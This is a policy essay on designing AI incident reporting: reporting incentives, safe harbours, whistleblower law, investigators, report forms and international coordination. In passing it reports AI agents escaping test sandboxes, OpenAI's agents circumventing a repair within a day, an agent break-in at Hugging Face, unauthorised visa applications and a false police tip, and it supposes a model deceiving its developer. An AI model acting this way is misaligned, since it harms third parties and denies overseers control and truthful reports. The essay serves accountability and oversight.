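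| Design | Cost of reporting | Cost of silence if discovered | Reporting is cheaper if the chance of discovery exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scheme | $13 million | $12 million | Never |
| Voluntary, with immunity | $4 million | $12 million | 33% |
| Mandatory, with penalties | $13 million | $32 million | 41% |
| Mandatory, with reduced penalties for prompt reports | $9 million | $32 million | 28% |
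| Voluntary, with public credit | $11 million | $12 million | 92% |

California's maximum penalty of $1 million would not change this company's decision. With that penalty, staying silent would cost $13 million if somebody discovered the incident, the same as reporting it, so silence would still save the company money unless discovery was certain.

Immunity does well in the table, but the $5 million a company saves on lawsuits is money that the people harmed do not receive. Reducing a fine costs the treasury instead, which is fairer to victims, and in this example it also persuades more companies to report. Public credit alone does little to encourage reporting after a break-in, but it could work for near misses, where there are no victims to sue and often no violation to fine. If a report on a near miss costs $1 million to write and brings $2 million of goodwill, the company gains by reporting,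 whatever the chance that someone else would have discovered the near miss.

Large penalties don't help if managers believe nobody will find out. In 2016 hackers stole data on 57 million of Uber's customers and drivers. State laws required the company to tell many of the people affected, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, was already investigating an earlier breach. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 and concealed the theft for a year, until new management disclosed it. Uber then paid $148 million to settle with the states, and a jury convicted its former security chief of obstructing the FTC's investigation.

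Companies also report for reasons not listed in the table. Anthropic, for example, disclosed its agents' visa applications and false police tip without a clear legal duty to do so. But the delays at OpenAI and Google show that such reasons are not always enough. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, concludes that voluntary reports "have proven insufficient" and wants mandatory reporting backed by a power to investigate serious incidents.

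A voluntary scheme can have penalties too. Kolt and Brass, in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, suggest that developers pay a bond before joining and get it back in stages as long as they take part in good faith. Losing a $20 million bond for hiding an incident would add as much to a developer's expected costs as a $20 million penalty. Combined with immunity, the bond would make reporting cheaper than hiding an incident whenever the chance of discovery exceeded 12.5%. But developers would first have to join, which they have less reason to do the more they have to hide.

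The table compares reporting with silence but doesn't measure how much a report contains. A company facing a penalty for silence may file two vague paragraphs. To deal with this, Kolt and Brass propose sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting, and approved auditors to help detect it. A regulator could also withhold the reduced fine until the company answers its questions and hands over the logs.

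### One government, two messages

By 30 September 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic amid scrutiny of incidents the companies had not disclosed, according to *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026). Eastland (2026) reported in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that in October the White House was treating legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety.

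On 14 October, five days after Anthropic published the visa and police incidents, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena. Curi (2026) broke the news in *Scoop*. Each demand ran to more than 50 pages and asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). The marketing materials matter because the FTC can act against deceptive claims, and an incident report may contradict an advertisement. The agency also planned to make senior executives testify and to send demands to other AI organisations. If these organisations include evaluators such as METR, developers may become more reluctant to give evaluators access.

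The investigation was already public before Anthropic's disclosure, so the disclosure did not start it. But a company with an unpublished incident of its own would have noticed that Anthropic got no visible reward for being candid.

At a closed meeting on 12 November, officials from the White House's AI task force told federal agencies that their old standards for acting on cyber incidents might be outdated and might discourage companies from sharing critical information. They called on agencies to limit regulatory liability for at least the next 12 months. *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news site 金融界, attributes this account to an official who asked for anonymity. A month earlier, the task force had warned developers of unspecified consequences if they failed to report. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, attended the meeting, according to Emergent's *White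 House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*.

The call was advice, and Reuters' account of the meeting, as summarised by EconoTimes, describes discussion of possible approaches but no new legal protection. On 7 December, the White House followed with a formal memo to agencies on safe harbours, which are promises not to use a good-faith report against whoever made it, or to reduce a penalty because of it. Geller reports that agencies must review their policies at once. Stan (2026), in *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat*, reports that they have 12 months to encourage voluntary reports, including those about incidents that no law requires a company to disclose, and that companies remain responsible for fixing what they report. 정 (2026), in *美, AI 해킹 위협 대응⋯자진 신고 기업 법적 책임 완화 추진*, adds that the memo also covers individuals who report weaknesses.

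The memo concerns cybersecurity, so it would fit the Hugging Face attack much better than the false police tip, which involved no break-in. It also can't bind private plaintiffs, state attorneys general or the EU's AI Office. A developer worried mainly about lawsuits would need Congress or state legislatures to grant protection.

### Can a company buy protection with a form?

Critics of safe harbours fear that a careless company could escape liability by filing a short report. *AI Liability Report The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) describes the usual answer, which is to demand something substantial in return, such as outside audits and disclosure of how the company works. An audit costs far more than a form, and it may catch the next problem. But however good the audit is, immunity from lawsuits still leaves victims without compensation.

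A law could deny protection for gross negligence, which roughly means ignoring an obvious and serious risk. This would exclude the worst conduct, but judges could disagree about whether OpenAI's decision to let its May test run continue was reasonable or reckless, so OpenAI's lawyers could not have told the company in advance whether a report would be protected. Clear conditions, such as deadlines for reporting and fixing the problem, give companies more certainty.

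Protecting the report but not the underlying facts works better. In the tenancy case, the screening firm's report to a regulator would stay out of court, but the applicant could still demand the log showing which court record the agent opened. This removes much of the unfairness, provided the applicant knows that an agent was used. A safe harbour should therefore apply only if the company also tells the people affected, at least where it can identify them.

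If legal protection for reports has an end date, lawmakers have to check whether it produced useful reports before they renew it. But companies may be unable to rely on protection that could lapse, which is also a risk with the 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act. A law can reduce this risk by continuing to protect reports that companies made before the end date. Twelve months, the period in the White House's call, is also short for judging results, because a lawsuit over an incident may start later.

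### Employees who report when the company does not

Protecting employees who speak up can make silence riskier for a company. In the example above, suppose the company puts the chance of discovery at 20%, and better protection for its engineers raises this to 35%. Reporting then becomes cheaper than silence under both the voluntary design with immunity and the mandatory design with reduced penalties, even with the same fines and immunity.

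California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing employees who warn the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager able to investigate, but it protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They must reasonably believe that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to employees who use it. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who is eligible and weakened safeguards that critics had sought.

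These provisions would not protect contractors, or an engineer on a product team who saw agents leave a sandbox. To be protected, a safety researcher who revealed the Hugging Face attack would need grounds to believe that it pointed to a danger on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. California's general whistleblower law protects employees in any job who report what they reasonably believe to be a breach of the law, but an agent's escape may not break any law.

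The EU's whistleblower directive protects more people, covering contractors and suppliers' staff as well as employees. It has applied to breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026, but it too depends on a breach. In the United States, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would also cover contractors. It would protect warnings about security vulnerabilities and serious dangers even if the company had broken no law. Protection would fit the events of 2026 better if it applied to any good-faith report of a control incident, because an engineer can recognise one without legal advice.

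Companies can use money to silence people whom the law protects. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it and threatened to cancel equity they had already earned if they refused. A law can void such agreements where they would stop someone reporting to the authorities. It could also reward people who report. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays 10% to 30% of the money it collects when a tip leads to penalties above $1 million. California's maximum fine is $1 million, so even the top rate would pay only $300,000, which is little to an engineer who may lose a career and shares worth several times as much.

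Anonymity is also hard to guarantee, because if only ten people had access to a test run, their employer can guess who reported it. A rule that punishes retaliation therefore matters more to these employees than a promise to keep their names secret. SB 53 makes retaliation cases easier for employees to win. Once an employee shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

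## Who should receive, investigate and publish the reports?

An engineer willing to report an agent's escape and a company that wants to obey the law both need somewhere to send their reports. Governments are naming new recipients faster than they are coordinating them. From January 2027, a developer may have to report a single serious incident to an emergency office in California, a financial regulator in New York, two agencies in Illinois and the AI Office in Brussels. A White House task force is building another reporting system. None of these would be much use to the tenant who lost a flat because of a mix-up of names.

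Wei and Heim report that 22 US federal agencies have set at least 45 requirements to report cyber incidents, some of them duplicates, which makes the reports hard to combine and learn from.

### What older industries chose

In the nine safety-critical industries that Wei and Heim reviewed, regulators usually receive the reports that companies must file. Agencies without regulatory powers mostly run voluntary schemes aimed at learning, because being unable to punish anybody makes it easier for them to win trust. Eight of the nine industries have official or company reporting systems as well as independent databases, while AI still relies heavily on independent databases.

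There is some evidence that compulsory reports to an enforcer change behaviour. Kesari, cited by Wei and Heim, found that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general cut identity theft complaints by 10.1% on average, possibly because companies took more care. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had also taken the key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole.

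But compulsory schemes mostly cover serious harm, which is a small part of what goes wrong. In one hospital study, 82% of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Industries usually collect reports of such near misses through voluntary schemes, but companies may not take part. The US railway regulator copied the pilots' reporting system and had NASA run it, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. AI developers compete more fiercely than airlines over safety-relevant information, and their staff have almost no unions to help run a scheme, so a neutral recipient like NASA may not be enough.

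Hardly any reporting system serves both learning and accountability, and Wei and Heim suggest that governments may need a separate system for each purpose. Their review describes what industries do, mostly in the United States, and doesn't test which design prevents more harm.

### Six possible recipients

The candidates for AI differ roughly as follows.

| Recipient | Expertise | Powers | Independence | Trust |
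|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sector regulator, such as the FDA | Knows its field well, AI models less well | Can inspect and penalise | Separate from developers, but open to lobbying | Victims have reason to trust it; companies will be guarded |
| Standards body, such as NIST | Knows AI testing well | Cannot penalise companies | Part of a government department | Companies may be fairly open; few victims have heard of it |
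| Emergency office, such as California's | Knows disasters; has to learn AI | Receives reports, but the attorney general enforces the law | Separate from developers | Companies know that an enforcer is close by |
| New independent investigator | Has to hire it | Depends on the law that creates it | High, if its budget is secure | Has to earn it |
| Industry body | Knows the models best | Only what members agree to | Low | High among members, low outside |
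| Non-profit database | Knows public cases; lacks internal records | None | High, but depends on donors | High among researchers; few companies take part |

Sector regulators are the obvious choice to receive reports of harms they already understand. A report of a missed tumour should go to the FDA whether or not software missed it. But sector regulators are poorly suited to harms that fit no sector. *AI incident reporting*, a 2024 paper by Shaffer Shane for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, argues that the UK government should have a central recipient for reports. ITPro's *Concern over AI harms prompts calls for UK incident reporting system* quotes the paper's finding that reports to existing regulators were "not likely to capture the novel harms posed by frontier AI".

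NIST would be in much the same position as NASA is in aviation. It could receive reports from engineers and testers, but it couldn't make a company hand over its logs. Bills in Congress have proposed establishing or exploring a voluntary reporting system at NIST.

Industry's main candidate is the alliance that proposed the SAFE reporting framework. According to TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity*, a company whose agent caused an incident would notify the affected organisation immediately, notify exposed customers within 72 hours, and file a confidential report within four business days. These deadlines are stricter than those in most of the laws. But the reports would go to the alliance, according to TinyFish's *what the evidence list actually defines*, so the companies under scrutiny would help run the body that holds the evidence.

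Non-profit databases could do much more if the other parties gave them information. Stanford University's database of dam failures, for example, combines records from federal programmes, engineers, professional organisations and private collections. Most of the top contributors to the AI Incident Database, however, come from civil society.

None of the six does well in every column, but reporters don't have to choose between them. Anyone in the United States who sees an oil spill or a railway accident can call the Coast Guard's National Response Center, which passes the report to the right agency. A similar center could pass on AI reports, much as the Stanford proposal suggests. Confidential reports from engineers would need a separate channel, at NIST for example, because few engineers would use a center that forwards their names to an enforcement agency.

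### Three channels

Dixon and Frase, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposed a combination of this kind in 2024. Their "hybrid" system has three channels:

- Companies must report certain incidents, usually to a government agency.
- Organisations and individuals in the field may report incidents that the legal duty doesn't cover.
- Members of the public, journalists and watchdogs report through an easily accessible form.

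Dixon and Frase propose that one authority set the minimum requirements for all three and that an independent board investigate significant incidents. They also suggest collecting some technical data automatically, which would help when nobody remembers which model version was running.

Reports from one channel can reveal gaps in another. If 50 tenants complain about a screening product whose maker has reported nothing, a regulator has reason to ask questions. The proposal is less specific about who the single authority would be, which is the hardest part politically. A later CSET report again urged mandatory reporting (Mitchell, 2025, *Georgetown researchers recommend mandatory AI incident reporting to help manage risks*).

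### GovAI's seven recommendations

After the incidents of summer 2026, Zaheed Kara of GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, published a brief in September on how to change the American state laws and the EU's rules. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that the public learned of the incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, the companies and the victims, although several jurisdictions already required reports. The table lists each recommendation with its supporting evidence and main weakness.

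| Recommendation | What supports it | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Make near misses reportable | An escape that harms nobody can expose the same weakness as one that does | The number of reports could be huge, and a vague definition invites evasion |
| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | At least four of the five best-known incidents of 2026 happened during tests | Outsiders rarely see internal tests, so they can't tell what a company left out |
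| Require independent investigation of serious cases | OpenAI decided what METR could examine | Few people have the skills, and many of them have worked for developers |
| Make agents easier to trace | Hugging Face could not tell whose agents had broken in | Criminals will remove or fake the label |
| Specify which data developers must keep | A repair at OpenAI erased the agents' early messages | Logs contain private data, and a fixed list will date quickly |
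| Pilot safe harbours | Candid reports can be used in lawsuits | Victims may lose compensation |
| Require plans for fixing failures, check them and share the lessons | OpenAI's agents got round its July repair within about a day | Somebody has to judge whether a fix works |

The same weakness as in the first recommendation has already caused problems in car safety reporting. When NHTSA's rules were unclear about which documents on safety defects car makers had to hand over, some makers denied a defect existed or gave confusing answers. One later recalled cars for the fault it had denied. A duty to report near misses would need a precise test, such as whether an agent reached an address outside its approved list.

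### Who investigates?

Reports are rarely enough to establish a cause. CSET wants an independent agency partly because important facts may not be apparent when a company files its report. GovAI notes that the EU's rules do not require an outside investigation even after a serious incident.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides the causes an investigator might look for into three groups (summarised in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026). System factors include the training data and learning methods, contextual factors include the agent's tools and any hidden instructions it encountered, and cognitive errors include misreading a request. When Claude submitted visa applications to a real government site, the contextual factors were a practice form that failed to load and a browser that could reach the internet.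 The cognitive error may have been treating the real form as a substitute for the practice one. To find out whether training had made that error likely, an investigator would need access to the model and its training records, which only Anthropic has.

The law would therefore have to let investigators demand logs, run the model, interview staff and publish their findings without the company's approval. They would not need the power to fine companies. The NTSB cannot issue fines, and Wei and Heim observe that companies have a motive to take part in its investigations because doing so gives them access to the findings.

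The computing needed for investigations is affordable. METR used about $400,000 worth of free model time on one incident, so ten investigations a year at that rate would cost about $4 million, excluding staff. An agency should pay for this itself and use another company's models to read the transcripts, because the developer's own models may share the faults of the one under investigation.

Keeping investigators independent will be harder, because the people best able to understand an unreleased model mostly work for developers or hope to. An agency can bar investigators from cases involving a recent employer and make them wait before joining a company they have investigated, but both rules reduce the already small number of qualified people. The agency also has to choose which cases to investigate. A year-long inquiry makes sense for a break-in or a death, but one study of what the cases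 had in common would be more useful for a thousand similar escapes from test environments.

### Who checks the fix?

GovAI's last recommendation matters most after news coverage has died down. An outside check of OpenAI's July repair before the attack on Hugging Face could have shown that the repair had not worked.

A useful plan would give the suspected cause, the change, the developer's deadline for making it, and a test that the system would fail if the change did not work. Whoever receives the plan should repeat the test on the next model as well, because retraining can bring back an old fault. For smaller faults, the developer could run the test and the agency could check a sample of the results.

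*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) goes further and proposes that developers be required to make a case that a model does not threaten national security before they deploy it, and to notify a government agency of incidents. The agency could then require every relevant developer to change its procedures, so companies could learn from attacks they had not suffered themselves. But if the agency misdiagnosed the problem, those developers would all adopt the same wrong remedy. It would be safer for the agency to order specific changes only when the cause is well established, and otherwise to tell developers what went wrong and let them choose how to prevent it.

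### What the public should see

Governments can't choose a publisher until they decide what to publish. California will release a yearly summary without company names, while NHTSA names the companies in its monthly crash data. SAFE would have companies publish preliminary findings within 30 days and report their progress on the repair after 90 days.

There is a strong case for naming a product that has harmed people, because others may still be using it. The agency could publish the company, product, version and type of harm after giving the company a few days to correct errors. It would have to withhold details that could help attackers until the developer had fixed the flaw. For near misses that staff report in confidence, the recipient might publish only the general lesson and combined totals, because a detailed account could reveal the developer. A non-profit database could then link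 the official records to court cases and news stories, which an agency may be reluctant to do.

### What a report has to contain

A shared form has to let an outsider identify the system, recognise when two reports describe the same event and judge how serious it was. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out the OECD's version. It has 29 criteria, selected from 88 candidates drawn from four sources, including the AI Incident Database and the OECD's portal for product recalls.

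Only seven of the 29 criteria are compulsory: a title, a description, how the AI system was related to the incident, who is reporting, supporting material, severity and the type of harm. The date, the country, the name and version of the system and the organisation behind it are all optional. This makes reporting easier for people who don't know these facts. But if most reporters skip them, nobody can reliably search the reports for other failures of the same model. The framework lets countries make more criteria compulsory.

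In *AI Incidents*, Dixon and Frase (2025) would ask companies for much more, including technical documents on the model and data, existing safeguards, the number of people exposed and whether the harm is reversible. They would require reports of near misses, such as a driverless car that runs a stop sign at an empty junction, but leave hazard reporting voluntary. Members of the public would fill in a shorter form.

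The template by Sidhu and colleagues deals best with facts that emerge slowly. Follow-up reports keep the first report's number, and reporters mark dates and figures as known, estimated or unknown. However, the template requires the model's name and version, and the tenant could not supply either. A sensible compromise is to require these only from companies. When a member of the public reports, the recipient would ask the company for them.

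A combined form for the tenancy case, with invented details, might look like this:

| Field | First report, from the tenant | Follow-up, from the software firm |
|---|---|---|
| Report number | 2027-0314 | 2027-0314 |
| What happened | A letting agency rejected me because of an eviction that was not mine | The agent matched a court record with the right name and the wrong date of birth |
| Date | 3 March (known) | 2 March (known) |
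| System | Product named in the rejection letter; model unknown | Product version 4.2; name and version of the model |
| Harm | Lost a flat; paid for a hotel | 31 other applicants probably affected (estimated) |
| Suspected cause | Unknown | No check on dates of birth; the clerk did not open the file |
| Amount of use | Unknown | 20,000 applicants screened with this version (known) |
| Correction | None known | Check added on 20 March; test results attached |

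The row on use gives the number of applicants, 20,000, so the 32 probable errors can be expressed as a rate of 0.16%. The OECD form records the extent of use only in broad categories, from a pilot project to widespread deployment. A firm that already keeps an exact figure could report it with little extra work.

### Why two authorities can't add up their counts

Even with a common form, authorities won't produce a common count if each applies its own definition. Suppose one developer's model, covered by both California and EU law, is involved in three events.

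| Event | California | EU |
|---|---|---|
| The model deceives its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, but harms nobody | Counts | Does not count |
| A user dies after a chatbot encouraged suicide | Does not count | Counts |
| The developer loses control of an agent, which shuts down a hospital's network, and a patient dies | Counts | Counts |
| Total | 2 | 2 |

The two authorities share only one event, although their equal totals could suggest that they have the same incidents. Adding the totals gives four incidents when there were three. California and New York have nearly identical definitions, so their totals are easier to compare, but adding them would double-count even more incidents because most developers would report the same ones to both.

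Authorities also have to agree on what counts as one incident, which Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem. If a faulty update makes an AI tool miss tumours at 40 hospitals, one authority may record one incident while another records 40. Both numbers are useful, since one is the number of faults and the other is the number of hospitals affected.

Authorities could keep their legal definitions and still produce comparable figures if they recorded plain facts about each event, such as whether anyone died and whether the developer lost control, and gave it a number shared with other authorities. An analyst could then remove duplicates and apply either definition to the whole set. This will not be possible with California's anonymous summaries, because nobody outside the state will be able to match its incidents with Europe's.

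### One model, many countries

An AI agent running in an American data centre can break into an Australian computer within a second, but there is no shared channel for reporting the break-in to Australia. OpenAI notified Australia of the Medicare breach through a public inbox.

China's reporting duties also differ from those in Europe and the United States. Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) describes rules under which providers of generative AI must stop illegal content or misuse, correct the problem and promptly inform the authorities. Illegal content in China includes banned political speech, so Chinese officials may receive many reports of things that would not count as incidents in Europe. The government of a country with no reporting law may receive no reports about a model, even if half the population uses it.

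The arrangement used in nuclear power could work for AI. The International Atomic Energy Agency generally expects a country to have its own reporting system before it joins the international one. National authorities then pass on only the events that others can learn from. A national AI body might keep the tenant's case and send abroad a warning that a widely used model mixes up people who have the same name.

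The OECD has done most of the groundwork for such an exchange. It has agreed definitions, the 29 criteria and a monitor that gathers incidents from the news, and it plans to let people submit reports to the monitor directly. OECD's *AI Incidents* states that the aim is consistent and interoperable reporting worldwide. The OECD's recalls portal already brings together notices from 47 jurisdictions, so officials have experience of sharing safety information. But the AI framework only describes what a report should look like, and doesn't require countries to collect reports or send them to anyone. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) records a meeting in December 2025 where participants discussed the institutions countries would need for serious incidents.

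On 30 November 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI for the country's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States, China and the EU. The compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute sees "significant limitations" in current safety methods. Those limitations make it more urgent to learn from failures.

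The compact is still a proposal, and G20 agreements are not legally binding. Britain intends to seek international agreement before passing its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Waiting to legislate has a drawback for incident reporting, because a government that receives no reports from companies has few to share. Even so, the G20 could quickly agree on some modest steps, such as naming a contact in every country for urgent warnings and using the OECD's criteria with the system's name and version made compulsory.

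### Too many reports

Broadening the reporting rules means more reports to read. One estimate cited by Wei and Heim puts near misses at up to 300 times as common as harmful events. If AI followed that pattern, 200 harmful incidents a year could come with as many as 60,000 near misses. At half an hour each, reading these would take 30,000 hours, or about 18 people working full time. A national agency could pay for that many staff, but a volunteer database could not. Sidhu and colleagues note the burden, but also that accepting it may be justified because harms that look trivial one at a time can be severe in total.

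AI-written reports could overwhelm an office of any size, since writing one costs a few cents and checking it may take an hour. In January 2026 the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, said they would stop paying for reports of flaws after receiving many worthless ones, often written by AI.

Software can filter such reports, but it makes mistakes. Suppose an office receives 500 genuine reports a month and 10,000 machine-generated false ones (these figures are invented). A filter that rejects 2% of the genuine reports and lets through 5% of the false ones leaves 990 to read instead of 10,500. About half of those are still false, and ten genuine reports are lost. If those ten came from people who write poor English or describe an unfamiliar kind of harm, the office would miss the information it most needs. Staff should therefore read a random sample of the rejected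 reports.

The office should not refuse reports merely because AI wrote them. The tenant may well ask a chatbot to help with the complaint, and an AI agent that detects a near miss may one day file the report itself. The office can instead ask for a detail that is hard to invent and quick to check, such as an application number that the software firm can look up.
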